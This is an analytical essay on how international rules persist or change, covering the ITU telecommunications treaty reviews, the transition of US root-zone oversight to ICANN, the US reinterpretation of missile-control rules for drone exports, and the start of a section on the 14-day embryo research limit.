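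ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records that the third group could agree on little. Members disagreed about whether having two versions was a problem, and even about whether their instructions allowed them to review the treaty provision by provision. Some wanted the treaty to cover subjects such as artificial intelligence, satellite constellations and data protection. Others thought an inflexible treaty was the wrong way to regulate technologies that keep changing.

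The group also tried to find out whether anyone still used the Regulations. European governments surveyed operators in their region and found none that did. Members of the Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), which brings together Russia and several other former Soviet states, surveyed theirs and found that operators cited the treaty in contracts or applied it indirectly. Each survey supported the position of the governments that conducted it. Both may be accurate, since operators in one region could have kept using the treaty after those in another stopped.

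Even the accounting rules have survived. Some members called them obsolete and suggested moving them into regional agreements, but others replied that operators in developing countries still use them and have no other legal basis for the system. Keeping the rules has almost no effect on operators elsewhere, who can sign commercial contracts instead, so those who want to remove the rules have little reason to press for it.

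The third group's report lists four options: stop discussing the treaty, pause discussion until there is agreement on what to do, set up another expert group, or hold a conference to revise or abolish the treaty. The members could not agree on any of them. Selim, who chaired the group, had rated a full revision by consensus "highly unlikely" and a partial one "unlikely". Abolishing the treaty would mean reopening the ITU's constitution, which lists the Regulations among the organisation's legal instruments.

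In a statement attached to the report, the RCC argued that states uninterested in the treaty should not prevent the others from improving it, and that those that preferred the 1988 version could keep it. It also accused some of the uninterested states of writing their own regional technology treaties, which other countries cannot join, while blocking work at the ITU that developing countries need.

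The law of treaties would probably allow this, but if only some members of the 2012 version joined the next one, three versions would be in force. The RCC's plan would give its members newer rules among themselves, but not the common rules that a worldwide treaty is supposed to provide.

### What happened in Doha

The question then went to the plenipotentiary conference in Doha, which ran from 9 to 27 November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reports that two days before the conference opened, a group of African countries proposed changes to Resolution 146, the basis for the reviews. Some of the proposals submitted to the conference would have reopened treaty negotiations, and others would have ended the reviews.

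Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) argues against a new treaty conference. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports open internet standards, expected one to revive the split of 2012 and to open the way for treaty rules on matters that engineers, companies and civil groups now handle together with governments. It has a stake in the outcome, because it wants bodies like the Internet Engineering Task Force to keep developing the internet's protocols. (The same disagreement about the role of governments runs through the dispute over ICANN.)

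Representatives of 179 states attended, and 158 signed the conference's Final Acts. Their decision on the Regulations is not yet public. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how members resolved the rival proposals, and that only authorised users can read the provisional Final Acts.

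The members probably did not decide to hold a new treaty conference, though the evidence from the announcements is weak. Such a decision would have been major news, but the headlines in ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* (2026) are about AI, resilience and communications on the Moon, and the summary in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) covers similar ground. It is harder to guess whether the members ended the reviews or asked for a fourth group, although they chose another group in both 2018 and 2022.

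### Why the radio rules keep changing

Some members of the expert group wanted one version of the Regulations for everyone, as with the ITU's other main set of rules, the Radio Regulations, which govern the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. The first version of the radio rules dates from 1906 and the latest changes from 2024. Almost the same members revised these rules at a conference in 2012, the year the telecommunications treaty split, and again at conferences in 2015, 2019 and 2023. ITU is preparing the next conference, in Shanghai in 2027, with lunar communications on the agenda.

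The regular calendar of radio conferences is one possible explanation. A government that dislikes a proposed radio rule cannot prevent the next conference just by refusing to agree that one is needed, whereas opponents of a new telecommunications treaty can do roughly that by keeping the plenipotentiary from calling one. A government that loses at one radio conference can also try again at the next, which makes defeat easier to accept.

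Scheduled reviews are probably not enough, however. The telecommunications treaty has been under almost continuous review since 2017, and the reviews have not changed its text. The comparison is imperfect because the expert groups could only write reports, but the Dubai conference had the power to revise the treaty and produced the split.

States have a stronger reason to share one set of rules for radio than for telephone service, because radio signals can interfere across borders. Suppose Kenya has agreed with Uganda to keep a frequency band for television, under an old version of the rules, and with Tanzania to use it for mobile phones, under a new one. A Kenyan transmitter near both borders can reach both neighbours, so Kenya cannot keep both agreements. Two versions of a telephone treaty cause much less trouble, because a carrier can settle its accounts with different countries under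 different rules. A government that rejected new radio rules would also risk interference with its own broadcasts and satellites, whereas the governments that walked out of the Dubai conference lost very little.

The radio rules also allow differences where signals do not interfere with each other. They divide the world into three regions, and footnotes list countries that use a band differently from their neighbours. States can therefore get local exceptions while remaining bound by the common rules.

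Governments compete hard for influence over radio, even though it is a technical subject. In Doha they contested a seat on the Radio Regulations Board, which registers countries' frequencies and considers complaints about interference. ComNews' *Агония в Дохе. Почему Россия проиграла борьбу за выборные должности в МСЭ* (2026), by a Russian journalist who attended, reports that Russia tried and failed to win back the seat it had lost in 2022. Satellite operators also stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on the rules.

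The type of dispute seems to matter more than the size of the stakes. Governments argue about who should get which frequencies, but they generally accept that the ITU should decide. A conference can divide up frequencies, phase in a change or give one country a band in return for another. In Dubai, much of the argument was about whether the ITU should have any say over the internet. Compromise is harder on that question, and even a vague sentence could look like a first step to those who opposed any ITU role.

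The history of the telegraph and telephone rules suggests that the need for common rules matters too. Governments revised the telegraph rules repeatedly after 1865, the last time in 1973. While each country had a monopoly carrier, nobody could complete an international call without the cooperation of the carriers at both ends, so everyone needed shared rules, as radio users still do. After 1973, fifteen years passed before the 1988 treaty and another twenty-four before Dubai, as competition gave carriers other ways to connect. But the internet spread in the same period, so the dates alone cannot show how much of the slowdown came from a weaker need for rules and how much from the argument over who should make them.

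## Who oversees the internet's root zone

While governments argued in Dubai over the ITU's role in the internet, the United States was approving changes to the root zone, the master list through which computers find all domain names. It held this role from 1998 to 2016, although it had described the role as temporary and planned to give it up by September 2000. No treaty protected the role and no other government had a veto, so the voting rules that make many treaties hard to amend cannot explain why it lasted.

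### How the root zone works

Computers look up a domain name from right to left. To find www.example.ke, a computer first queries a root server to learn which machines handle names ending in .ke, Kenya's domain. Those machines direct it to the ones for example.ke, which supply the website's address. The root zone lists only top-level domains, such as .ke and .com, and the machines that handle them. Whoever controls the root zone can therefore decide who runs .ke but can't decide what Kenyans publish there.

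Everyone needs the same list, because two different lists could send the same name to different places. NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), the American policy statement that led to ICANN, mentions rival systems such as AlterNIC, which only a fraction of internet users could see. Like a new address format, a rival list is not much use until most other people adopt it.

ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates the system and decides which top-level domains to add. It also runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which processes changes to the root zone, hands out blocks of IP addresses to regional registries and records the technical numbers that internet protocols use. Until 2016, ICANN ran IANA under a contract with the US government.

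### A temporary role

IANA began as the work of Jon Postel, a graduate student in Los Angeles who took on the list of names and addresses for the ARPANET. He kept doing similar work for decades under contracts with the US Defense Department. By the late 1990s, businesses relied on the internet and a growing share of its users lived outside the United States. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, decided to hand the work to a new private corporation, which became ICANN.

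NTIA received more than 650 comments on its draft plan. Almost everyone who discussed the new corporation supported it. A few people wanted the US government to stay in charge, and a few others suggested the United Nations or the ITU. NTIA ruled out management by national governments or intergovernmental organisations. It planned to supervise ICANN only until the corporation was stable, and no later than 30 September 2000.

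The deadline was weaker than it looked because it applied only if the US government judged the corporation to be "established and operationally stable", and because the policy statement did not have the force of law.

In the meantime, a change to the root zone involved three organisations. If Kenya wanted a new operator for .ke, ICANN would check the request, NTIA would authorise it, and the American company Verisign would edit the root zone and distribute it to the root servers.

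In June 2005 the US government stopped describing its role as temporary. NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005) said the United States would "maintain its historic role" in authorising changes to the root zone to preserve stability, and it gave no end date.

### The challenge at the UN summits

Serious pressure for change began at the World Summit on the Information Society, a two-part UN meeting. Governments at the first part, in Geneva in December 2003, could not agree on who should manage the internet, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a group to study the question. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had forty members from governments, companies, and non-profit and campaigning groups. They objected to "unilateral control" of the root zone by the United States and agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent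 role, but they could not agree on what should replace US control and proposed four options.

| Proposal | Who would oversee the root zone | What would happen to ICANN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A council of governments under the UN, with companies and civil society as advisers | It would answer to the council |
| 2 | No special oversight body | Its committee of government advisers might get a larger role |
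| 3 | A council led by governments, for matters of national interest | It would get an agreement with its host country |
| 4 | A committee appointed by a council of governments | A reformed version, linked to the UN, would be led by the private sector |

Brazil was among the sharpest critics. Newswatch's *EU Tries to Unblock Internet Impasse* (2005) quotes its delegation as complaining that "only one nation decides for all of us". Some delegates also told the reporter that anger over the Iraq war had carried over into the talks.

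The European Union had sided with the United States until the last weeks of the negotiations. It changed its position on 28 September 2005, a move that ITU's *Cracks appear in Fortress Internet* (2005) calls a radical shift. The European Union's *Proposal for addition to Chair's paper Sub-Com A internet Governance* (2005) called for governments to jointly set principles for matters such as changing the root zone, but to stay out of daily operations. The United States rejected the plan, according to CORDIS, the EU's research news service.

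In *From Oversight to Enhanced Cooperation*, the EU's lead negotiator, the British official David Hendon, recalls that about 500 delegates were still deadlocked in Tunis two days before the second part of the summit opened. He concluded that they could agree only on ambiguous "language that no country currently owned". He came up with the phrase "enhanced cooperation", and the American and Brazilian delegations indicated that they might accept it.

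The World Summit on the Information Society recognised in its final text that the existing arrangements had "worked effectively" and that all governments should have an equal role. It called for a process towards enhanced cooperation, which it did not define, and for a new discussion body, the Internet Governance Forum. An EU source quoted by the German broadcaster DW conceded that American oversight was "not immediately challenged".

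Ambiguous wording in the road traffic treaty let both sides do what they wanted. That was not possible in Tunis, where the two sides disagreed about whether the United States should keep approving changes to the root zone. Leaving the question open in the text favoured the existing arrangement, under which the United States approved them.

Accounts differ on whether American pressure also mattered. On 7 November, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez wrote to the British Foreign Secretary, whose country held the EU presidency. JURIST's *Rice letter instrumental in keeping US control over internet* (2005) suggests that the letter may have prevented a change. Hendon denies that it had any effect on the negotiators and writes that no British minister or senior official mentioned it to him. He is a good witness to the negotiations themselves, but he could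 not know how ministers in other capitals reacted to the letter before they agreed their delegations' instructions.

Even a united opposition would have struggled to change this arrangement, because a vote at a UN summit could not cancel a contract between the US government and a Californian corporation. Other countries could have set up their own root zone, but they would have risked cutting their citizens off from part of the internet. They would also have needed root servers to distribute it. The Working Group on Internet Governance noted that the existing operators had no formal relationship with any authority, so a new UN body would have had to persuade them to cooperate. Technical organisations put a high value on keeping the network stable and undivided, and the critics also treated stability as paramount.

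### From the Snowden disclosures to the handover

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed that the agency was collecting communications on a huge scale. The surveillance had almost nothing to do with control of the root zone, since approving changes to a list of top-level domains does not let anyone read email. But the disclosures made it much harder to present the United States as a neutral guardian of the internet.

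That October, the heads of ten organisations that run the internet's technical infrastructure met in Montevideo. The organisations included ICANN, the Internet Engineering Task Force and all five regional address registries. W3C's *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation* (2013) records their concern about surveillance and their call for "accelerating the globalization of ICANN and IANA functions", with all governments on an equal footing. The internet scholar Milton Mueller described this in *The core Internet institutions abandon the US Government* (2013) as a break with three decades of American dominance. Paul Wilson, a signatory, gave a less dramatic account on CircleID, explaining that the Internet Society had called the meeting to discuss current technical issues.

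On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to give up its role, and asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a plan. The plan needed broad support and had to meet four conditions:

- It had to support the multistakeholder model, in which governments, companies, engineers and civil society make decisions together.
- It had to keep the domain name system secure and stable.
- It had to meet the needs of those who use IANA's services.
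- It had to keep the internet open.

NTIA added that it would not accept a plan to replace it with a government-led or intergovernmental organisation. This excluded most of what the critics had proposed in 2005.

The hardest problem was how to control ICANN after the contract ended. While the contract existed, NTIA could threaten to give it to somebody else. CircleID (2014) quotes Mueller's warning that ICANN, like any organisation, wanted autonomy and that "countervailing forces" would be needed to keep it in check. The groups concerned with names, addresses and protocols each drafted part of the plan, while another working group negotiated new rules for ICANN itself. These rules let the groups represented in ICANN jointly reject its budget or remove its board, and let an independent panel review its decisions.

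The work took longer than NTIA had hoped. Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* reports that in August 2015 NTIA extended the contract by a year, to 30 September 2016, and kept the option of up to three more years. The combined plan was ready in October 2015 except for one item. NTIA announced its approval on 9 June 2016, according to Assistant Secretary Lawrence Strickling's *Update on the IANA Transition* (2016).

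Many members of Congress were suspicious of the handover. ICANN (2014) collected early reactions, including one demand that the contract "under no circumstances" pass to a government. In September 2016 Senator Ted Cruz and his allies tried to stop the handover through a spending bill, arguing that it would give authoritarian states more power over what people can publish online. They failed, and four states then asked a federal court in Galveston, Texas, to block the transfer. NTIA's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016) reports that the court refused and the contract expired on 1 October, sixteen years and a day after the original "outside" date.

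The change took almost thirteen years from the Geneva summit. Writing the new rules and getting them past American opponents took the last two and a half.

### What changed and what stayed the same

The handover ended what *Last Formal Tie To Historic US Internet Control Is Cut* (Ermert, 2016) calls an era of direct American oversight, but ordinary internet users would not have noticed any difference.

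| | Before October 2016 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises changes to the root zone | NTIA | No government |
| Who performs the IANA functions | ICANN, under contract with NTIA | An affiliate of ICANN, under contract with ICANN |
| Who edits and distributes the list | Verisign, under an agreement with NTIA | Verisign, under contract with ICANN |
| Main outside check on ICANN | NTIA could move the contract | The groups represented in ICANN can remove its board |
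| Formal role of governments | Advisory committee | Advisory committee, with a share in the new powers over the board |
| Where ICANN is incorporated | California | California |

The new affiliate is called Public Technical Identifiers. Its agreement with ICANN includes procedures for customers to complain and escalate disputes, according to Domain Mondo (2016), a site about domain names. ARIN's *IANA Stewardship Transition Completed* (2016) explains that the regional registries' own agreement with ICANN started when the old contract ended. NTIA reports that Verisign's new contract took effect on 24 October 2016.

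ICANN gained the most, because it no longer had to compete for a government contract. The technical organisations gained agreements they could enforce themselves. Governments that had wanted a UN body gained formal equality with the United States only because it gave up its special role. ICANN remains subject to American courts and sanctions law. NTIA had anticipated complaints about this in 1998, when it replied that the corporation "must be headquartered somewhere" and that people would object to any other country too.

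### Why the United States gave up its role

One explanation is that the shock came when an alternative was already available. The United States had resisted pressure from other governments in 2005, but in 2013 the pressure came from ICANN, its own contractor, and from engineers' organisations that shared its dislike of intergovernmental control. The United States announced its withdrawal five months after the Montevideo statement. ICANN had been doing the work for fifteen years, so nobody had to build a new institution from nothing.

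On another reading, the United States gave up a formal role to preserve the arrangement it preferred. It had ruled out intergovernmental control in 1998 and did so again in 2014. By then, its right to approve changes had little practical use and gave critics their best argument for a UN body. After it gave up that right, they could no longer complain that one nation decided for everyone. Even Hamadoun Touré, the head of the ITU, welcomed the announcement in a statement that CircleID reproduces.

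The terms of the handover fit this second reading much better. A government that was simply giving in to its opponents could hardly have set conditions that excluded their main proposals. But the United States had held the same preference since 1998, so that preference alone cannot explain why it acted in 2014 rather than in 2000 or 2005.

NTIA attributed the timing to ICANN's improved accountability and competence and to growing international support for the multistakeholder model. It did not mention surveillance, but this is only weak evidence against the first explanation, because American officials had an obvious reason not to credit Snowden. NTIA's internal records from before June 2013 would be more useful. If they show that officials were already planning to let the contract lapse, the disclosures affected only the date of the announcement. If officials were instead preparing to renew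 it, the disclosures may have brought the change forward by years.

Most likely, the disclosures made the role politically harder for the United States to keep, and it gave the role up in the way that conceded the least to other governments. This fits the view that a rule changes once the powerful state behind it starts to lose from it. The "prepared alternative" was also only partly ready, since an organisation was available to take over but the rules for holding it to account took until 2016 to write and put in place.

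### The UN's twenty-year review

The UN General Assembly reviewed the results of the two summits in December 2025. Its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), Resolution 80/173, affirms that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". It keeps the 2005 working definition, under which governments, companies and civil society develop shared rules "in their respective roles". The resolution endorses the multi-stakeholder model in general terms but gives the UN no authority over ICANN or the root zone.

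The resolution also makes the Internet Governance Forum a permanent UN body. The forum holds an annual meeting that anyone with a stake in the internet can join, and it has inspired more than 170 national, regional and youth versions. It cannot make binding decisions. Until 2025 its mandate ran for fixed terms, so opponents could have ended the forum by refusing to renew it. Now they would need to win a decision to abolish it.

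The forum's funding is uncertain. UN staff estimated that the decisions on the forum would require about $1.4 million and six posts, subject to the UN having enough cash, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). The Assembly has asked the Secretary-General for a proposal on sustainable funding.

Governments adopted the text by consensus after months of negotiation, according to the French domain registry Afnic. The United States did not call a vote, but it objected to international organisations "setting a standard that legitimizes international governance of the Internet" and dissociated itself from any language that conflicted with its position. It still supports the multistakeholder model. India welcomed the permanent forum but wanted clearer recognition that states have the primary role in global decisions. Saudi Arabia pointed to the passages from Tunis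 on the responsibilities of governments.

The Assembly did not settle what "enhanced cooperation" means. In its resolution, it recalled that a working group had tried to develop recommendations on the subject, and it reaffirmed the wording that Hendon chose in 2005 because both sides could accept it. The next review is due in 2035.

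## Drones under a missile export agreement

The United States gave up its role in the root zone largely on its own terms. It had even more freedom over its drone exports, because the agreement that restricts them is voluntary. The agreement was made in 1987 to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. From 2018 the United States tried to get the other members to relax it for slower drones. When that failed, the United States changed its own policy while the agreed text stayed the same. In July 2020 it announced that it would interpret the agreement differently, and in September 2025 it decided to review drone sales much as it reviews sales of fighter jets.

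### What the agreement restricts

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an arrangement between governments whose industries supply missile technology. The G7 countries negotiated it in secret from 1983 and announced it in April 1987. It now has 35 members, including Russia (since 1995), Turkey (1997) and India (2016). The MTCR is soft law, under which each government decides whether to allow a sale, and the agreement sets no penalty for ignoring its guidelines.

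Brockmann, Bromley and Héau (2022), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads*, describe two categories of exports:

- Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their main subsystems and the factories that make them.
- Category II covers less capable systems and a long list of parts and materials that also have civilian uses. Governments consider these exports case by case.

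MTCR members apply a "strong presumption to deny" Category I exports, even to each other. The MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer* allow such exports "only on rare occasions", after the buyer's government has given binding assurances. Until further notice, they rule out exports of factories that make Category I items.

The two figures go back to a US Defense Department working group in June 1983, according to Speier's first-hand account, *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), which CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (2025) quotes at length. A specialist at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest nuclear weapon a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group based the range on Korea, the most compact region where such missiles seemed likely to spread, and judged that military planners there would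 want to reach about 300 km. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) instead traces the range to the Scud, a Soviet missile. Both may have mattered, since the Scud was the main missile the founders wanted to contain.

These range and payload figures were a reasonable proxy for nuclear danger in the 1980s. Missiles were so inaccurate then that even a large conventional warhead would often miss, so a country that built a long-range missile probably wanted to put a nuclear weapon on it. Precise guidance has since made the same range and payload useful for conventional warfare and surveillance.

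Suppose that ten systems once exceeded the threshold, nine of them meant for nuclear weapons, and that today a hundred exceed it, with still only nine meant for nuclear weapons. The threshold still covers all nine, but it now also covers 91 other systems instead of one. Any rule that uses a measurable quantity as a stand-in for danger can become less precise in this way, including rules for AI based on computing power.

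### Why drones fell under a missile rule

A drone on a one-way flight can do the job of a cruise missile, and the agreement treats the two alike. According to Alberque and Wright, the agreement has included drones since 1992, when members extended it to anything without a pilot that could deliver chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Defense News' *US to push new rules for drone treaty in November* (2018) says a "technicality" classed large drones as single-use missiles. Their inclusion was less accidental than that suggests, because Category I names reconnaissance drones and target drones, which armed forces use for shooting practice. The drafters knew drones existed but seem not to have foreseen how many governments would want large ones for purposes unrelated to nuclear weapons.

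The agreement exempts crewed aircraft, so a government can sell an F-16 fighter without overcoming the presumption of denial, even though the F-16 can carry far more than 500 kg and flies much faster than most drones. The American MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that cruises at about 370 km/h, is in Category I. Supporters of change argue that governments should treat large drones as aircraft because they return from their missions. The case for treating them as missiles is that a buyer could convert them into missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), experts have worried about this for at least 25 years, but two reports by the research organisation RAND, in 2014 and 2018, played down the risk.

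A fixed threshold also treats similar aircraft very differently. A drone that can carry 510 kg for 310 km is in Category I, while one that can carry at most 490 kg is normally in Category II however far it flies.

### A proposal that needed every member's consent

By 2013, American manufacturers were complaining publicly that the threshold was an obstacle to selling large drones abroad, as Fortune's *The 1987 missile treaty holding back America’s drone industry* reported that year. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Aims to Expand Drone Sales* (2020) traces the push for looser export rules back nearly a decade, to when sales to American defence and intelligence agencies were levelling off.

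The United States first circulated a paper in 2017 that suggested moving aircraft slower than 650 km/h into Category II. According to *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, by the American official Ford (2020), it formally proposed a limit of 800 km/h in March 2018. Either limit would have moved the Reaper and the Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone that cruises at about 575 km/h, into Category II. The formal proposal kept cruise missiles in Category I at any speed, defined cruise missiles, and included a method for measuring how fast a drone can fly.

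Technical experts from all the members normally have to agree on a draft change to the list of controlled items before the annual plenary can adopt it by consensus. The United States spent more than two years trying to win over the 34 other members. Ford counts five meetings of the technical experts, two policy meetings between plenaries and two plenaries, as well as many bilateral talks, and says that American officials repeatedly adjusted the proposal to meet objections.

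Members keep their discussions confidential, so it is hard to tell who blocked the change. Ford hints at Russia when he says that "a bellicose geopolitical revisionist" could hold up a sensible reform. Brockmann and colleagues, who interviewed delegates, name Russia as the main opponent, but on this point they cite the Defense News report of September 2018, which mentions no Russian objection. Russia was probably the main obstacle, but its reasons are unclear. It did not oppose all reform of missile controls, since its deputy foreign minister called for talks on a binding global missile treaty in October 2021.

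Members other than Russia may have had doubts about the proposal. Ford complains of stalling by "some" members. Alberque and Wright attribute the failure to competing commercial and non-proliferation interests and to a disconnect between technical experts and political representatives. Once one member refuses, the others can keep their doubts to themselves, so the outcome does not show how much support the proposal had.

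### The United States changes its interpretation

On 24 July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat a "carefully selected subset" of drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II. This made, for its own exports, most of the change it had failed to get adopted for all members of the agreement.

Ford argued that this was consistent with the guidelines, which create a presumption against Category I exports. If nothing could overcome that presumption, it would be a ban. He compared it to the presumption of innocence, which a court sets aside when the evidence proves guilt. The guidelines also leave each sale to the judgement of the exporting government.

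The comparison with criminal trials also shows the weakness in Ford's argument. A court overcomes the presumption of innocence for one defendant at a time, on evidence about that defendant, whereas the new policy overcame the presumption of denial in advance for a whole class of aircraft. That is hard to reconcile with "only on rare occasions". Ford stressed that officials would still examine every sale, refuse any that seemed intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction, and demand assurances about how the buyer would use the drone. These safeguards are real, but they are much the same as those already applied to Category II.

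Ford had a stronger case when he denied that the guidelines had ever banned such sales. Wilson and Swope (2025), in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, argue that the United States had turned the presumption of denial into a policy of denial, even for close allies, and that no other country read the guidelines so strictly. If so, American officials had already been reinterpreting the agreement for years, making it stricter rather than looser.

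The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy and added to it just before leaving office. The second Trump administration then went further.

| Date | Exports affected | New American treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2020 | Selected drones slower than 800 km/h | Category II, with no presumption of denial |
| 7 January 2025 | Certain Category I missiles, drones and space rockets, for partners with strong export controls | More flexibility to approve sales case by case |
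| 15 September 2025 | Military drones | Review similar to that for crewed fighter aircraft |

The State Department said the September decision would make deliveries of American products more reliable and the country's drone industry more competitive. An unnamed official told Reuters more bluntly that the United States would become the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American think tank on air power, had urged Congress to define drones as aircraft by law, but the administration made much the same change without a new law.

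The speed limit therefore mattered for only about five years. Ford's remedy for drones was another fixed technical figure, although he had observed that rules based on such figures go out of date. For cyberspace, he praised American proposals that define bad conduct by its effects.

The first reinterpretation came about seven years after the public complaints of 2013 and 28 months after the formal proposal. American manufacturers gained, as did governments that the United States had refused to sell to. Rival manufacturers stood to lose sales, and members that valued a common restraint became less sure that the largest arms exporter would observe it.

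### Who sold drones in the meantime

American officials and manufacturers argued that the rule left the market to competitors, especially China, Israel and Turkey. Stone and Catchpole (2025), in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, report that these rivals often sell drones with few or no restrictions. China and Israel are outside the agreement, although both have declared that they follow its guidelines. China applied to join in 2004, but several members, including the United States, objected to its weak export controls. Excluding China kept it from gaining a veto but left a major competitor outside the agreement.

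Jordan, for example, turned to another supplier. The agreement had kept it from buying armed American drones, according to Reuters' *Trump aims to sidestep another arms pact to sell more US drones* (2020), and by 2018 it owned a Chinese CH-4. Perhaps eighteen countries had armed drones by that year, and Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A way to rein in drone proliferation* (2018) attributes their accelerating spread to exporters, such as China, that are willing to sell widely. Press and expert reports name China and the United Arab Emirates as exporters of Category I drones, though the Emirates deny producing any.

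Turkey fits the argument less well because it is a member of the agreement. In its 2025 paper, CSIS, a Washington think tank, blames the agreement for Ukraine flying Turkish Bayraktar drones rather than American ones when Russia invaded in February 2022. But Turkey succeeded by selling a smaller aircraft. The Bayraktar TB2 carries far less than 500 kg, so it falls in Category II, which the presumption of denial does not cover. An American drone of that size would have been in Category II as well.

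The arms control analyst Rachel Stohl made a similar point about the whole market. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) quotes her prediction that the new policy would not open markets that China and Israel already dominated, because buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones. Later figures give her some support. *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites data from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, showing that the United States and Iran account for 86% of military drone exports. Most U.S. shipments went to Ukraine, but as of September 2025 the United States had not been selling or donating large drones to Ukraine, for fear that Russia would capture the technology. Most U.S. shipments were therefore probably drones that the threshold had never done much to restrict.

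For large drones, the evidence suggests that the rule restrained American sales more than it restrained the spread of drones. It is harder to say how many sales went to other suppliers instead. A country that the United States refused might have bought a comparable Chinese drone, settled for a smaller one, or gone without. The rule would have achieved nothing only in the first case, and a count of Chinese exports does not distinguish that case from the second. A better test would be to compare the range and payload of the drones that each refused government requested with those of the drones it eventually bought.

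The agreement has a better record on missiles. Alberque and Wright credit it with helping to slow or stop several programmes, including Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together. They say diplomatic and economic pressure also contributed. Missiles were easier to contain in the 1980s because the members controlled much of the technology that a new producer needed. They no longer had that control over drones once China and others could build them.

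### One member rewrites a shared restraint

The case for reinterpretation concerns American influence as well as lost sales. American exporters usually attach conditions on how a buyer may use a drone and whether it may transfer it to others, and American officials can check that the buyer complies. If the buyer goes to China instead, the United States loses that influence. Ford concluded that keeping the old threshold could therefore be worse for non-proliferation than relaxing it.

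Critics were more worried about the precedent. Stohl argued that the decision "allows others to ignore international restraints", and an American official told Reuters that it could weaken compliance by countries such as Russia. Senator Bob Menendez objected that it would supply deadly weapons to governments that abuse human rights. His concern was reasonable, since Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among those hoping to buy, but the United States could refuse particular buyers under its ordinary arms export policy, regardless of the missile agreement.

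Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in February 2018 that if members relaxed the rule for drones because armies now used them in ordinary warfare, they could later use the same argument to relax it for conventionally armed missiles.

American policy has since moved in that direction. In 2021 the United States agreed to sell Australia Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can carry 500 kg for more than 1,000 km. The January 2025 guidance explicitly covers missiles. In September 2025 CSIS called for a presumption in favour of missile exports to close allies, arguing in part that missiles are now ordinary weapons. A bill in Congress would remove the presumption of denial for NATO members and certain other allies.

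However, the drone policy may not have caused this. The United States had a separate agreement with South Korea that limited South Korean missiles and drones. In 2012, eight years before it reinterpreted the rule for drone exports, the United States raised the missile range limit from 300 km to 800 km and loosened the limits on drones. It lifted the last restrictions in 2021. If the United States wanted better-armed allies, that would explain the changes for both drones and missiles, even if neither set a precedent for the other.

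### How others have responded

Brockmann and colleagues describe the international response to the 2020 decision as muted. They found no member that had publicly questioned whether the American decisions on South Korea and Australia complied with the guidelines. China, which is not a member, did criticise the Australian deal.

This silence is hard to interpret. Some governments may have agreed that the rule was out of date, and Ford says that many had supported the American proposal. Others may have disliked the decision but seen no point in quarrelling with their main ally. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, members also had a more serious dispute. They cancelled one policy meeting that April, and many refused to join outreach visits while Russia held the chair. Wilson and Swope suggest finding a way to make decisions without Russia, or forming a new group that excludes it.

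Saudi Arabia will be an early test of whether the 2025 decision changes drone sales. Stone and Catchpole report that the decision cleared the way for the kingdom to buy more than 100 Reapers, which it had requested that spring. It is unclear whether the sale has gone ahead. Even if it does, one large order would not show whether the United States had won back the wider market or whether other members now feel free to write their own exemptions.

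China has meanwhile been revising its own thresholds, which it can do without any other government's consent. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, reports that the commerce ministry tightened controls on some higher-risk drone equipment and eased procedures for products now common in civilian use. The ministry announced the changes on 19 October 2026, to take effect on 18 November.

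## The 14-day limit on growing human embryos

No treaty limits how long scientists can grow human embryos, so any government could change its own limit. Yet almost every country that specifically permits embryo research has some version of the rule that scientists must stop growing an embryo by 14 days after fertilisation. An American advisory board proposed the limit in 1979, and Britain made it law in 1990. No large industry depends on it. Scientists have argued for a longer limit since 2016, but in December 2026 the British limit was still 14 days.

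### Why day 14

In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm in a laboratory. In May 1979 an ethics board advising HEW, then the US health department, concluded that research on IVF embryos was acceptable under certain conditions. One was that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory "beyond the stage normally associated with the completion of implantation", when it has embedded itself in the womb. The board put this at 14 days. It thought that an embryo deserved "profound respect" but not necessarily the full rights of a person. It defined "acceptable" as ethically defensible but still open to legitimate dispute.

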